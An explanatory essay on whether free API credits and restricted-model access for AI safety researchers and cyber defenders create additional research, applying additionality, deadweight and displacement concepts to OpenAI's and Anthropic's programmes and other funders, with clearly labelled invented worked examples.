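# Does free AI access for safety work change what gets done?

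## What subsidised access is and how its effect is counted

Subsidised access is the use of an AI model, free or below list price, for a stated purpose. AI developers, governments and charities offer it mainly to AI safety researchers and to people who defend computer systems against attack. It usually comes as credits, a prepaid balance that often expires after a set time. The holder can spend credits only on one provider's models or computers, not on an assistant's wages or a rival company's model.

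Credits pay for use of the API (application programming interface), which lets a researcher's own software send text to a model and collect the replies. Most experiments on models need the API rather than a chat window. For example, a test of how often a model misleads its user may send it thousands of variants of one question. The provider charges by the amount of text sent and received, so larger experiments cost more.

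Few developers run a standing programme of this kind for safety researchers. The Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk non-profit, compared seven large developers in July 2025 and listed free credits at two, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude). Google DeepMind supplied mentors to a training programme for safety researchers. The institute found neither mentoring nor funding at Meta, DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI. But Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI had published the weights of their leading models, which are the numbers that make up a trained system. A researcher with a large enough computer can run these models without asking or paying the developer.

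### The terms of the two researcher programmes

As of August 2026, OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers up to $1,000 in credits for any of OpenAI's publicly available models. The credits expire after twelve months, with no extensions. OpenAI encourages early-stage researchers to apply and says it especially wants to help those "with limited financial and institutional resources". According to the *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants need a current affiliation with a university, another research organisation or a non-profit that does research. Reviewers check whether the proposal fits the programme's priorities and whether the applicant and institution are genuine.

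OpenAI reviews applications every March, June, September and December, and credits arrive four to six weeks after the decision, so someone who applies in early April will probably start work in July or August. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* also lists subjects well beyond safety in the narrow sense, including the economic effects of AI, interface design and the combination of language models with images and sound. A count of OpenAI's grants would therefore overstate the number of safety projects.

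Anthropic is stricter about subject. According to its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), it gives credits only for work on AI safety and alignment (making a model's aims match what people want), and only on topics it considers high priority. Successful applicants get $1,000 in credits, or more in rare cases. Anthropic reviews submissions on the first Monday of each month. It receives thousands of applications a month, sometimes thousands in a week, and does not reply individually to those it turns down. A research group can apply once and share the credits among its members.

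These sums are small by the standards of the field. Anthropic's separate programme for scientists offered up to $20,000 per project, according to the University of British Columbia's *Anthropic's AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025). OpenAI pledged $1 billion to the defenders of water systems, power grids, local banks and other essential services in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). That is a million times its researcher grant, although it also covers training, technical support and partnerships.

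### A lower price and a permission

A provider can lower the price of a model that anyone may buy, or it can give permission to use a restricted model, which people can't buy at any price without approval. A programme may do either or both.

The two researcher programmes do little more than lower the price. Anthropic's credits cover its standard models but not non-public ones, and its programme does not include fine-tuning (further training of a model on the researcher's own data). Grantees of both companies must still follow the ordinary usage policies, so a researcher who gets a model to produce harmful output in order to study the failure can face the same enforcement as any other customer.

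Anthropic grants permissions separately from subsidies. It gives only a very limited number of partners access to non-public models, which they test before release, and close collaborators of its staff can seek an exemption from the usage policy. In special cases it lets people use certain retired models at the standard price. The Future of Life Institute noted a rarer arrangement in which Anthropic had given Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, the same access as an employee. OpenAI's Daybreak programme for cyber defenders combines subsidies and permissions, with its mainline models in one tier and specialised cyber models for approved organisations in another.

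A discount and a permission have different counterfactuals, the term for what would have happened without the subsidy. A researcher who doesn't get a discount can still buy access to the model. She can pay from a grant she already holds, find another funder, run fewer trials, move to a cheaper model, or drop the project. Anthropic reminds applicants who cannot wait for the monthly review that they may buy credits in the meantime. A researcher who doesn't get permission to use a restricted model can't buy access at any price, so the comparison is with the best model she could have used instead, or with the same work done later, once the provider had released the model to everybody. Even then, the permission may not account for all the work done on a restricted model, because a defender who used one to find a flaw might have found it with a public model. How often that is so depends on how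 far ahead the restricted model is at the time.

What researchers would do without a discount also changes over time. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI began offering 100,000 academics free use of its most advanced models through 2027, and that each can invite four collaborators from the same institution. Free ChatGPT access can't replace API credits for running a large automated experiment, but it may well replace them for a researcher who mostly wants help writing code or reading papers. A $1,000 grant to that researcher would have made more difference in 2025 than it does now.

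### Additionality, deadweight and displacement

Economists face the same problem when they appraise government subsidies for housing or industrial research, and their concept of additionality applies here too. Additionality is the share of the subsidised work that would not have happened, or would have happened later or less well, without the subsidy.

An example in the *Additionality Guide* (2014), written by Britain's Homes and Communities Agency for housing and local growth projects, shows why a before-and-after comparison is not enough. Employment in an area rises from 8,000 jobs to 20,000 over ten years while a public scheme is running, an apparent gain of 12,000. If employment would have reached 15,000 without the scheme, the scheme added only 5,000 jobs. If employment would have fallen to 5,000, the scheme added 15,000. The recorded figures are the same in both cases, and the results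 differ only because of the estimate of what would have happened without the scheme. The British government has since withdrawn the guide as out of date, but HM Treasury's current appraisal guidance, *The Green Book* (2026), uses the same benchmark and calls it "business as usual".

For a credit programme the formula is:

additionality = (work done with the programme − work done without it) / work subsidised

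The result is 0 if every grantee would have done the same work anyway, and 1 if none of them would have done any of it. It can fall below 0, meaning the programme sets the field back, if enough grantees delay their work to wait for free credits. For example, a researcher who would have paid for access herself in April but waits until July for the credits loses three months.

Deadweight is subsidy spent on work that the recipient would have done and paid for anyway. The *Economic appraisal glossary and abbreviations* from Northern Ireland's Department of Finance also includes any help beyond the minimum needed to secure the project. Suppose a student needs at least $300 of help to go ahead with a project and receives $1,000. Her project is wholly additional because it would not have happened without help, but $700 of the grant is still deadweight. A standard $1,000 grant will produce some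 deadweight of this kind when projects differ in size.

Displacement occurs when a subsidy replaces money that another funder would have given to the same work. Officials often use the word more broadly, for any loss of activity elsewhere that offsets the gain. That would include a safety project that a researcher abandons to take up one that comes with credits. In *Revisiting leverage* (2018), the charity evaluator GiveWell calls the narrower case "funging", from fungibility, and calls the reverse, where one funder's spending draws in another's, "leverage".

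When a charity's spending draws in money from another funder, GiveWell subtracts what that money would have achieved elsewhere. In its example, a charity spends $5,000 on a programme that saves 1,000 lives, and this causes a government to contribute $5,000 that would otherwise have saved 250 lives. GiveWell attributes the difference, 750 lives, to the charity and counts only the charity's own $5,000 as the cost. AI credits often do the opposite and displace another funder's money. By the same reasoning, whatever the displaced money goes on to achieve should then be added to the credits' effect.

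### Whether, how large, when and on what

A grant can also change work that would have gone ahead in some form. *Measuring the Effects of Public Support Schemes on Firms' Innovation Activities* (Falk, 2006) sorts the effects of research subsidies into categories that fit credits fairly well. Project additionality means that the recipient would have cancelled the project without support. Scale additionality means that support made the project larger, as when a researcher tests six models but could have afforded only two without it. Acceleration additionality means that support changed the project's timing, such as by letting it start earlier or finish faster. Scope additionality means that support moved the work into new fields or partnerships.

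Credits can change the scope of research without changing the number of projects, so this effect is easy to overlook. A doctoral student who would have studied machine translation may choose an alignment question because Anthropic pays for the model use. She still writes one thesis, but it is now about safety. The OECD's *Government R&D Funding and Company Behaviour* urges evaluators to look at this kind of effect, on the conduct and direction of research as well as its amount. They would need some care, because an applicant can also describe a project she already had in mind in the funder's preferred terms, and a list of funded titles would look the same in both cases.

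A formula that counts projects doesn't capture effects on timing, because a study that appears in March scores the same as one that appears in September. The Homes and Communities Agency suggests discounting later results where the difference in timing is large. The size of that discount is a matter of judgement for research on models that developers replace every few months.

### An invented example

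The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic. A provider makes 100 grants of $1,000 in credits, each for one project, and knows what every recipient would have done without the grant.

| Without the grant, the recipient would have | Grants | Projects without the grants | Additional projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| paid for the same project | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| used another funder's money for the same project | 20 | 20 | 0 |
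| done a project of half the size | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| done nothing | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 82.5 | 17.5 |

The provider can truthfully report 100 supported projects, but only 17.5 are additional, so additionality is 17.5 per cent. The first row is deadweight and the second is displacement. The programme gave away credits with a face value (their value at list price) of $100,000. That is about $5,700 for each additional project, nearly six times the $1,000 per project implied by the provider's report. Whether that is expensive depends on what a safety project is worth and what else the money could have bought.

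Credits can cost the provider much less than their face value. List price includes a margin over the cost of chips and electricity, and credits that expire unused cost almost nothing, though they still count in an announced total. If serving the credits costs 40 per cent of list price, again an invented figure, the programme costs $40,000 and each additional project about $2,300. Additionality is still 17.5 per cent, because the provider's cost doesn't change what people would have done without the credits.

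That lower figure leaves out the sales that the provider gave up. In the example, the recipients and the other funder would together have bought $82,500 of credits, assuming they bought from the same company. Serving the 17.5 projects that would not otherwise have run costs another $7,000, so the provider is $89,500 worse off than with no programme, or about $5,100 per additional project. A provider loses more on deadweight, where it forgoes the full price of a sale, than on an additional project, where it pays only for the computing. A provider that wants to stretch its budget therefore has a commercial as well as a charitable reason to look for applicants who could not pay.

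The grants also free up money that others would have spent on access. HM Treasury treats a subsidy as a transfer, with a cost to the payer and an equal benefit to the recipient, so society is neither richer nor poorer until somebody acts on it. The effect therefore depends partly on what the other funder does with the $20,000 it no longer has to spend. If it pays for 20 new safety projects of $1,000 that nobody would otherwise have carried out, the total rises to 37.5 additional projects and the cost at face value falls to about $2,700 each, or about $1,100 at the provider's 40 per cent. If only 17.5 per cent of its new projects are additional, as with the provider's grants, the total rises to 21 and the cost is about $4,800 each at face value. If it spends the money outside safety, the count for safety stays at 17.5. The 60 researchers who would have paid for their own access also have $60,000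 to spare, and some of that might go into further safety research.

The result is most sensitive to the first row, which is the hardest to observe. Moving ten recipients from "paid for the same project" to "done nothing" raises the number of additional projects from 17.5 to 27.5 and lowers the cost at face value to about $3,600 per additional project. A provider whose estimate for the first row was slightly wrong would therefore misjudge its programme's effect by more than half.

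### Finding out what would have happened

One way to fill in the table is to ask the recipients. Falk points out that their answers can be trusted only if they don't answer strategically and can accurately imagine what they would have done without the support. A grantee who hopes for a second grant has a motive to say that the first was indispensable. OpenAI lets past recipients apply again and invites them to describe their progress. To check such answers, Falk used a survey of about 1,200 Austrian firms. She compared what firms said they would have done without public support with what other firms did after being refused it. She also found that support affected results only once it passed a threshold. A study of firms cannot establish that the same is true of individual researchers, but if something similar is, a single grant of $1,000 might be too small to show up in what they publish.

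The other way is to screen for need before paying. *The additionality of housing supply interventions* (2023), a research report for the British government, drew on a sample of some 100 past interventions, and its case studies found little deadweight in many of the projects. The researchers attributed this to robust appraisals, in which officials had tested whether each development was financially viable without support. For a $1,000 grant, such a test might cost more than it saved. OpenAI's preference for poorly funded researchers is a rough substitute, but the reviews it describes check relevance and legitimacy, not whether the applicant has her own budget.

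Rejected applicants offer better evidence than either method, because researchers can observe what they did without the credits. Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month, so it has a large pool of them. Simply comparing them with the winners would still mislead if the winners had stronger proposals to begin with. A near-miss comparison reduces that problem by comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly lost. The funder has to keep its rankings and follow up with the people it turned down.

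## The view that free access makes new work possible

Supporters of free access think the price of using models keeps some capable people out of safety research and makes other researchers' studies weaker than they could have been. Anthropic wants its credits to "lower the barrier to entry" for researchers on the topics it favours, and OpenAI's stated preference for poorly funded applicants suggests a similar aim. Neither company reports on its programme page what rejected applicants went on to do, so the case for free access rests mostly on argument and on what researchers say about their own projects.

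The British government's AI Security Institute makes a bigger claim in *The Alignment Project*, which describes a fund launched in 2025 with companies and charities. The fund can add computing power and API credits to its cash grants, "enabling technical experiments beyond typical academic reach". The first round awarded more than £27 million to more than 60 projects, or roughly £450,000 each. Grantees can also get advice from the institute's own alignment researchers, so it would be hard to tell how much the credits contributed to even a very successful project. The institute says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

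In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) base their case for access on the public's need for independent checks. Their report, supported by the Mozilla Foundation, covers six developers and draws on documents and interviews with researchers. Outsiders can study a closed model only through the developer's own interface, and large automated tests may require a paid API account with high rate limits (caps on usage in a given time). Researchers with little money give up first, so the developer's claims get less scrutiny. Harrington and Vermeulen add that company staff can miss faults because they know the design too well, and that no single outside body has all the expertise needed. By this argument, an extra outside tester is valuable even if the total number of papers stays the same. But they didn't measure whether credits produce extra testers.

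*AI labs can boost external safety research* (2024), a post by Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, lists five ways for companies to help outside researchers: better access to models, releasing other research materials, publishing safety research, API credits and mentoring. Better access includes early versions, fine-tuning, models without safety filters and a view of the model's internal activity, none of which a discount on the public API provides.

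Some of this information is out of date. In 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen put OpenAI's review time at four to six weeks, but OpenAI now reviews quarterly, which is slower. Stein-Perlman found nothing to list for Microsoft, which has since joined OpenAI, Anthropic and others in backing the Alignment Project. Anthropic's usual grant is still the same size.

Harrington and Vermeulen also wanted independent bodies to hand out the credits, because a developer can favour research that suits it. They saw the National AI Research Resource pilot, an American government scheme that distributes donated computing and model access, as a possible template. OpenAI had given it $1.25 million in credits for work on safety, evaluation and AI's effects on society, while Anthropic's donated credits did not cover research on model safety. The pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first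 two and a half years, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), but that figure does not measure how much additional work the pilot made possible.

### People with time but no money

Most simply, credits make new work possible by covering a cost that would have stopped it. A student with an idea and some free evenings might drop the idea because she has no grant and would have to pay for model use before she has any results to show a funder. A volunteer who maintains open-source software may likewise have time to check the code but no employer to pay for a model that could help.

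BlueDot, a non-profit that runs courses on AI safety, called a lack of resources such as computing power "a common barrier" to its participants' projects. It set up small grants for people who could not reasonably afford what they needed.

If BlueDot is right about applicants to other programs, many of those Anthropic and OpenAI reject probably abandon or scale back their projects. No one appears to have published a follow-up of rejected applicants that would test this. The number of applications to Anthropic is weak evidence that applicants need free access, because a researcher who could easily pay $1,000 still has a reason to apply.

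OpenAI's affiliation rule also excludes independent researchers, who are some of the people this argument is about. Students who change universities can't transfer their credits, and OpenAI tells them to submit a new application.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), Geodesic Research thanks the AI Security Institute for free access to Isambard, a computing cluster run by the University of Bristol, and says that only this support made the work possible. It simply says that it "used" free credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to generate synthetic data and have models grade results. The researchers may not have chosen every word of the acknowledgement carefully, but the difference is plausible. Geodesic also had philanthropic funding from Coefficient Giving, so it might well have bought the API use itself, whereas time on a large cluster is much harder to replace.

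### Money that can't be spent in time

Some researchers have money but can't spend it on a model. A university grant, for example, may not cover API use. The researcher then has to get an exception or write the cost into her next grant proposal, which can take a year. By that time the developer may have replaced the model she wanted to test. Credits don't go through the purchasing office because the developer adds them directly to her account. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* cites a 2024 survey in which 85 per cent of academic AI researchers reported no cloud-computing budget. This suggests the problem could be common, though cloud computing and API use are different purchases.

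How much time the credits save depends on how a researcher would otherwise pay for access. OpenAI's quarterly reviews are faster than applying for a new research grant but much slower than paying by credit card. Anthropic's monthly reviews are faster, and BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* promises a decision in about five days. A researcher who can pay for herself and claim the money back saves no time through either developer's programme.

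Even with credits, a grantee on OpenAI's free tier who needs a higher rate limit must add a valid payment method. OpenAI places a temporary $5 hold on the card, but the credits still cover her use.

Anthropic gives an email address for urgent problems, and its example is a researcher who has suddenly used up her credits before a major conference. This hints that running out of credits can hold up research, but comparing dates would give better evidence. If credits reduce delays, winners should start and publish earlier than applicants who narrowly missed out and did the same kind of study anyway. The developers already know when each person applied and when each winner first used the credits, but they would have to ask the unsuccessful applicants when they started and published.

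### Bigger studies and newer models

Credits may change the design of a study that would have gone ahead anyway. A researcher who pays nothing for each reply can test more models, repeat each test more times, and use a closed frontier model (one of the most capable available) instead of a small open one.

Repetition matters because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question 1 per cent of the time, ten independent tries have a 10 per cent chance of showing the fault at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10). A hundred tries have a 63 per cent chance, and 300 have a 95 per cent chance. At an invented price of one cent per reply, a study with 1,000 such questions would cost $100 for ten tries each, $1,000 for a hundred and $3,000 for 300. The researcher would publish one paper in each case, but the study with ten tries per question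 would miss most of the rare faults.

Several papers report such limits. *Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a safety study, covers only open models. It says a lack of computing power kept it to models of at most 70 billion parameters (weights), and warns that larger commercial systems may behave differently. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) compares models from three periods and reports that "institutional resource limits" restricted its experiments on the newest models.

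The most detailed account comes from *The Calibration Floor* (2026), a study of whether models can correct their own answers. The largest model that would run on the study's own hardware had 9 billion parameters, so it used the free tier of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, to check two much larger ones. OpenRouter withdrew one of the free models partway through, which left one test with no data and another with 153 of its 200 questions. The other model hit a daily quota, and data collection finished about a day later. The free versions also didn't report the probability the model assigned to each word, which made several planned measurements impossible.

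The damage could probably have been avoided for less than $100. The check needed 1,200 questions in all, which would have cost a few cents each on a paid account, assuming that paid versions were available. Supporters of free credits can argue that even a tiny grant would have improved the paper, while sceptics can argue that something other than price stopped the researchers from paying such a small amount.

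Larger-scale evidence shows that academics often test models weaker than the best available, but not why. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras (2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. He scored the models on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many tests, and the median paper's models were 10.45 points below the best one publicly available at the time of the evaluation. Publication delays can't explain that gap, because it already existed when the experiments were run. The cause might be price, habit, a wish to match earlier studies, or a long delay between designing an experiment and running it. The evaluation dates are also uncertain, since only 18.4 per cent of the papers whose full text Gringras examined gave one.

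Medical research gives a reason to doubt that price is the only obstacle to testing current models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, while the median preprint (a paper posted before peer review) tested one released three months before. Trials are slow to set up and publish, and free credits would do little to speed up either step.

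A closer test would compare papers whose authors thank a developer for credits with similar papers whose authors paid for access. If cheaper access changes how studies are designed, the papers with credits should test newer models, include more of them, and report more runs of each. Developers could also produce this pattern through their choice of which proposals to support.

### A first project for newcomers

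A small project can also help someone enter the field, because they can publish a short account of it and use that to apply for a training programme or a job. BlueDot offered participants in one of its project courses small grants for API credits and rented chips because it didn't want a lack of money to stop them from building a portfolio.

If this works, a newcomer's first project matters less than the career that may follow. As an invented example, suppose that BlueDot gives 50 newcomers $500 each, and that one of them becomes a safety researcher who would otherwise have done something else. Even if the other 49 grants changed nothing, the total cost is $25,000 for what may be a whole career, so a supporter might accept a great deal of deadweight in a programme for beginners.

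BlueDot's own account is more mixed. *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* reports 77 grants averaging about $650. Most paid for computing power and API credits, typically a few hundred dollars at a time, so that people could test models, train small ones or repeat earlier safety research. BlueDot looked for a specific cost that was holding the work back, which is a more direct check of need than either developer describes. Yet it judged that some of its most valuable grants had gone to something other than computing power or API credits. It had also invited some people to apply for money for work they were already doing, so those grants may have sped up the work but did not start it.

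The programme has since grown to 1,359 grants and $4.3 million, and it now pays for living costs, travel and events as well. BlueDot pays in cash, so a grantee who needs time more than credits can ask for money to cover it. It requires a completion report within 60 days of the end of the work or the grant period. These reports show whether people finished their projects. To show that the grants brought people into the field, BlueDot would have to find out what both grantees and narrowly rejected applicants were doing a year or two later.

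### Different questions rather than fewer papers

Academics who can't afford a model usually study another question instead. A critic can therefore object that free access doesn't add to research, because each paper it makes possible replaces another. Supporters can accept that papers are replaced and still say that something is lost without free access, because the missing papers may be the ones that check the most powerful models. The credits would then change which questions academics study, an effect called scope additionality.

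There is some evidence that research topics shift with access to computing power. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) found that as companies pulled ahead in computing power, academic-only teams accounted for a smaller share of research on the topics that need the most of it, especially large general-purpose models. Academics also turned towards open models that companies had already trained. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a workshop report for the US National Science Foundation, says that most academics can work at large scale only with a company, typically on a problem that interests the company. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that groups without such resources may be able to study small models but unable to challenge claims about frontier ones.

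This supports the view only in part. Academics' share of the papers on a topic can fall because companies publish more, even if no academic changes subject. The evidence is also mainly about the computing power needed to train and run large models, and $1,000 in API credits can't substitute for that. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists the lack of evidence on feasible solutions as a key gap in what is known about the divide between rich and poor research groups.

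A move to open models is not always a loss. Harrington and Vermeulen note that research on how a model works internally requires the ability to inspect and modify it, which the closed developers' APIs did not allow. OpenAI lists this research among its areas of interest, but its credits pay only for use of its API. A student who wants to study a model's internals may therefore do better with an open model, even if access to a closed one is free.

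Credits can also steer research towards the developer's interests. Harrington and Vermeulen warned that OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere might influence what people study by listing the subjects they preferred, and that a developer could give low priority to commercially awkward proposals. Anthropic's narrower choice of subjects gives it even more influence. That influence may help safety research as a whole but weaken independent scrutiny of Anthropic.

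The companies could measure how strong these effects are at little expense by comparing what rejected applicants proposed to study with their later papers, which are public. If access determines which topics researchers choose, rejected applicants should publish about as much as successful ones, but either move away from the questions they proposed or study them with open models instead.

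## The view that credits mostly pay for work that would happen anyway

Sceptics accept that people do useful research with free credits, but doubt that the credits cause much of it, because many recipients would have found another way to pay. There are four main arguments for this view, and they don't depend on each other. Critics of the programmes have a separate concern, that developers can choose who studies them.

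### Access is cheap next to labour

Brandon Riggs posted *At what level of compute spending will AI Safety research be cut* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who want their time and donations to do as much good as possible. He asked how much computing a safety experiment could use before it stopped being a good use of charitable money. He listed sums from $5,000 to $50,000 and noted that such amounts begin to compete with the cost of saving a life through GiveWell's recommended charities.

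One reader questioned the focus on computing rather than salaries, since the figures were low compared with one researcher's annual pay. Another commenter thought it very unlikely that a $10,000 computing bill would make an otherwise worthwhile safety project not worth doing, because the people usually cost far more. The commenter was defending expensive experiments, but the same reasoning counts against free credits, since a $1,000 discount would decide whether a project is worthwhile even less often than a $10,000 bill, which hardly ever does.

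Suppose a project is worth V dollars to whoever decides whether it goes ahead, labour costs L, and access to models costs A. The project is worth doing without credits if V is greater than L + A, and with credits that cover all of A if V is greater than L. So the credits can change the decision only if V falls between L and L + A.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project's labour costs $40,000 and its API bill is $1,000. Credits then change the decision only for projects worth between $40,000 and $41,000. If the possible projects are spread evenly in value from nothing to $200,000, those projects make up 0.6 per cent of the ones worth doing with free access. With a $10,000 bill, the share is about 6 per cent.

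But this assumes that whoever pays for the labour also pays for access, and can afford both. A student's time may be valuable, but nobody pays her for it. If she has $200 to spare and the experiment costs $1,000, she can't run it, even if it is worth $100,000 to the world. BlueDot's early terms for project grants fit this case, since they covered computing, software and recruiting people for experiments, but typically not the applicant's own time. BlueDot also told people on its projects course that API credits were "expensive", though a laboratory with salaried staff might hardly notice the same bill.

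The formula also counts only whether the project happens, so it leaves out any extra trials that credits add to a project that would go ahead anyway.

Riggs replied that some projects he had heard about could spend as much on computing in a month, or even in days, as a high yearly salary. In such projects, access is not cheap compared with labour. But a standard $1,000 researcher grant wouldn't help much, since it would cover only 2 per cent of a $50,000 bill. Small credits therefore seem most likely to decide whether a project happens when the bill is modest and the researcher has almost no cash. The section on whether price holds researchers back compares actual stipends and computing budgets.

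Access may not stay cheap. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reports that competition has pushed AI companies to set low prices, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were still losing money in March 2026 despite getting discounts on computing. If the list price is below cost, every customer already receives a subsidy, and credits only remove the rest of the bill. By May, according to Willison's *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* (2026), companies were reportedly surprised at how much their staff's use of models was costing them. Those bills cover whole workforces, so they are a poor guide to the cost of one experiment, but they suggest that the argument will weaken if researchers start to hand much of their daily work to models and pay list price for it.

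### Proven applicants have other options

A funder that wants results will tend to choose people who have produced them before. Those people are also the most likely to have an employer, paying customers or another grant, so a funder that gets better at choosing people who will succeed may also give more of its money to people who didn't need it.

OpenAI's credits for cyber defenders are a good example. In *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI committed $10 million in API credits and named four security companies among the first recipients. Socket and Semgrep work on securing the components developers use to build software. Calif and Trail of Bits combine AI models with experts who look for flaws. OpenAI said it wanted more teams with a "proven track record" of finding and fixing flaws in open-source code and in the systems behind essential services.

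When OpenAI introduced the credits, it pointed out that many organisations have no round-the-clock security team. The first recipients are specialists who may protect such organisations indirectly by fixing software they use. That could be a sensible way to help, but a security company may well have paid for the model without the credits, which is probably less likely for a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software.

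Choosing proven teams can still be right if they are productive enough. Suppose an experienced team fixes 50 flaws with its credits and would have fixed 40 without them, so the credits add ten fixes. A beginner with the same credits fixes five flaws and would have fixed none. Only 20 per cent of the experienced team's fixes are additional, compared with all of the beginner's, but the experienced team still adds twice as many. If it would have fixed 48 anyway, the beginner is the better choice. A funder would rarely know the real numbers, but it needs to estimate both output and additionality.

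Even an experienced team that can afford a model may choose to spend its money on something else. A security company, for example, has good reason to use its paid API account for clients and much less reason to use it on free software that nobody pays it to check. Credits for open-source work could change what the company does, but they could equally pay for checks it was already doing for publicity. A list of recipients doesn't show which of these happened.

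Some charitable funders try to avoid this problem when choosing who hands out their money. Manifund, a funding platform, gives budgets to individuals called regrantors, who make their own grants. Its criteria, as the grants directory Granted AI reproduces them, favour regrantors who don't already have easy access to funding, because well-connected people might use the budgets "less counterfactually", since they could have found donors for the same projects. A credit programme could similarly ask applicants whether they could easily get funding elsewhere. BlueDot comes close by looking for "a clear role for funding" in each application.

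The argument applies less well to the two researcher programmes. OpenAI favours early-stage and poorly funded researchers, who are less likely to be able to pay for the work themselves, and Anthropic selects projects mainly by subject. The argument also doesn't apply to permission to use restricted models. Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase, which have joined OpenAI's scheme for access to its cyber models, could afford almost any API bill, but they couldn't have bought a restricted model elsewhere if OpenAI had refused them access.

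As more money enters the field, more of the credits given to strong applicants may pay for work that would happen anyway. *Regranting in 2026*, a Manifund post, says that "everyone" expects a lot of money from Anthropic and OpenAI to flow into AI safety soon, but that good opportunities are lacking. Manifund was recruiting people to give money away, so it had an interest in making this claim. If the post is right, a researcher with a strong record will have several funders to choose from, and each will make less difference to her.

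### Other funders can cut their own grants

Suppose a charity plans to give a researcher $60,000, with $55,000 for her time and $5,000 for access to models. An AI developer then awards her $1,000 in credits. The charity can reduce its grant to $59,000, and her project goes ahead as before. The developer reports one more supported project, but the only effect of its credits was to save the charity $1,000.

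Other funders also pay for access. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, expected to spend about $40 million over five months through a call for safety research proposals that closed in April 2025. It welcomed requests ranging from quick grants for API credits to start-up funding for new research organisations. BlueDot offers up to $20,000, and its application form takes about 15 minutes. Researchers can therefore apply elsewhere with little effort if OpenAI turns them down, and they have less reason to do so if it accepts them.

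Credits already seem to replace other funding for startups. OODA Loop's *AI Giants Are Handing Out Tons of Free Computing Power* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that some founders say they won't need to raise money as soon as they expected. These founders presumably planned to build their products anyway, using investors' money. They may still have benefited, for example by keeping a larger share of their companies.

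Credits are less likely to displace other funding when they are small and hard to predict. A grant-maker may not think it worth reopening a $60,000 budget to recover $1,000, and may not hear about the credits at all. The researcher then keeps both and can run more trials. A funder can more easily take credits into account when the award is large and the researcher wins it before applying for other money. To see how often credits displace other funding, funders could compare how much applicants with and without credits request for access.

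When a funder does cut its grant, the freed money may still go to safety work, and perhaps to better safety work, because cash can pay for a researcher's time and credits can't. BlueDot, for example, could put more money into the non-computing grants it rates so highly if free credits covered more of its applicants' API bills. A developer that gives only credits would then unintentionally be helping to pay for people's time.

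Money freed by credits does less good where funders are short of good proposals. Coefficient Giving said it could spend substantially more than $40 million, depending on the quality of the applications. A funder in that position was not rejecting good projects for lack of $1,000, so saving it that much would probably not have led to another project that year. Displacement is therefore a stronger objection if Manifund is right that opportunities are scarcer than money.

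### Credits as a way to win customers

Credits are also a sales tool. A company that gives them away can gain customers, goodwill and information about how people use its models. Sceptics conclude that the company will give most of its credits to people who are likely to keep using its products, whether or not they needed help.

The offers to startups support the claim that credits follow expected sales. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic are giving away millions in computing power* reports that OpenAI offered $2 million in credits, in exchange for shares, to each company in Y Combinator, which invests in and trains startups. Anthropic responded by raising its own offer from $30,000 to $500,000, without asking for shares. OpenAI then matched the $500,000 and kept a further $1.5 million available in return for shares. Y Combinator takes in about 800 companies a year, so the two developers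 could give away up to $800 million in credits annually without asking for shares. Each startup could get 500 times the usual researcher grant from either developer. Startups may use models far more than a researcher does, but the size of the gap fits the claim.

Cloud computing companies did the same before them. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, found in its *Cloud services market study final report* that these companies compete mainly for customers moving to the cloud for the first time. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, reported in 2023 that some offered startups up to $200,000 in credits over two years. It warned that credits could lock customers in, because a customer that has built its systems around one provider faces high costs if it leaves. According to a LexBlog summary of the French opinion, the largest offers went to customers who might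 later buy a lot, and smaller providers could not necessarily match those offers.

Safety researchers are probably harder to lock in, because someone who has written a program to send test questions to one company's model can often adapt it easily to another's. Credits from OpenAI may still steer researchers towards its models. This could be good for scrutiny, since OpenAI would be paying for more tests of its own products, but it is less helpful for a study that compares several companies.

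OpenAI says its cyber partners will help it "learn from real-world use, improve our safety systems" and make its defensive tools more useful to others. It also wants them to share what they discover. It does not mention sales, although the partners include large banks and security companies that many AI developers would like as customers.

None of this shows that the supported work would have happened anyway. A gift can serve the giver and still make a large difference to the recipient. The French authority was concerned about lock-in, but it also found that cloud credits were valuable to startups because they could avoid large investments that might have held them back. A company that expects later sales may also give away more than it would purely as charity.

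The sales motive affects who gets the credits. A company has a commercial reason not to give them to its own paying customers, but it counts a new customer as a success even if that customer would have done the same work with a rival's model. For example, if a security team was about to pay Anthropic to scan its code and uses free OpenAI credits instead, OpenAI has gained a user but the scan would have happened anyway. A volunteer who would never have paid any company is a poor sales prospect, yet her scan happens only because of the credits. A company that judged its programme by later sales would therefore tend to choose the security team, even though giving the credits to the volunteer would get more work done.

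### Developers choosing their own critics

A developer that benefits from its programme may also prefer researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) raised this concern about company access programmes in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They described a "strong impression" among researchers that contacts at OpenAI made it easier to get into the company's programmes, while people without contacts might get no answer. The evidence came from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, which they acknowledged were an imperfect sample that left out anyone already deterred by the legal risks.

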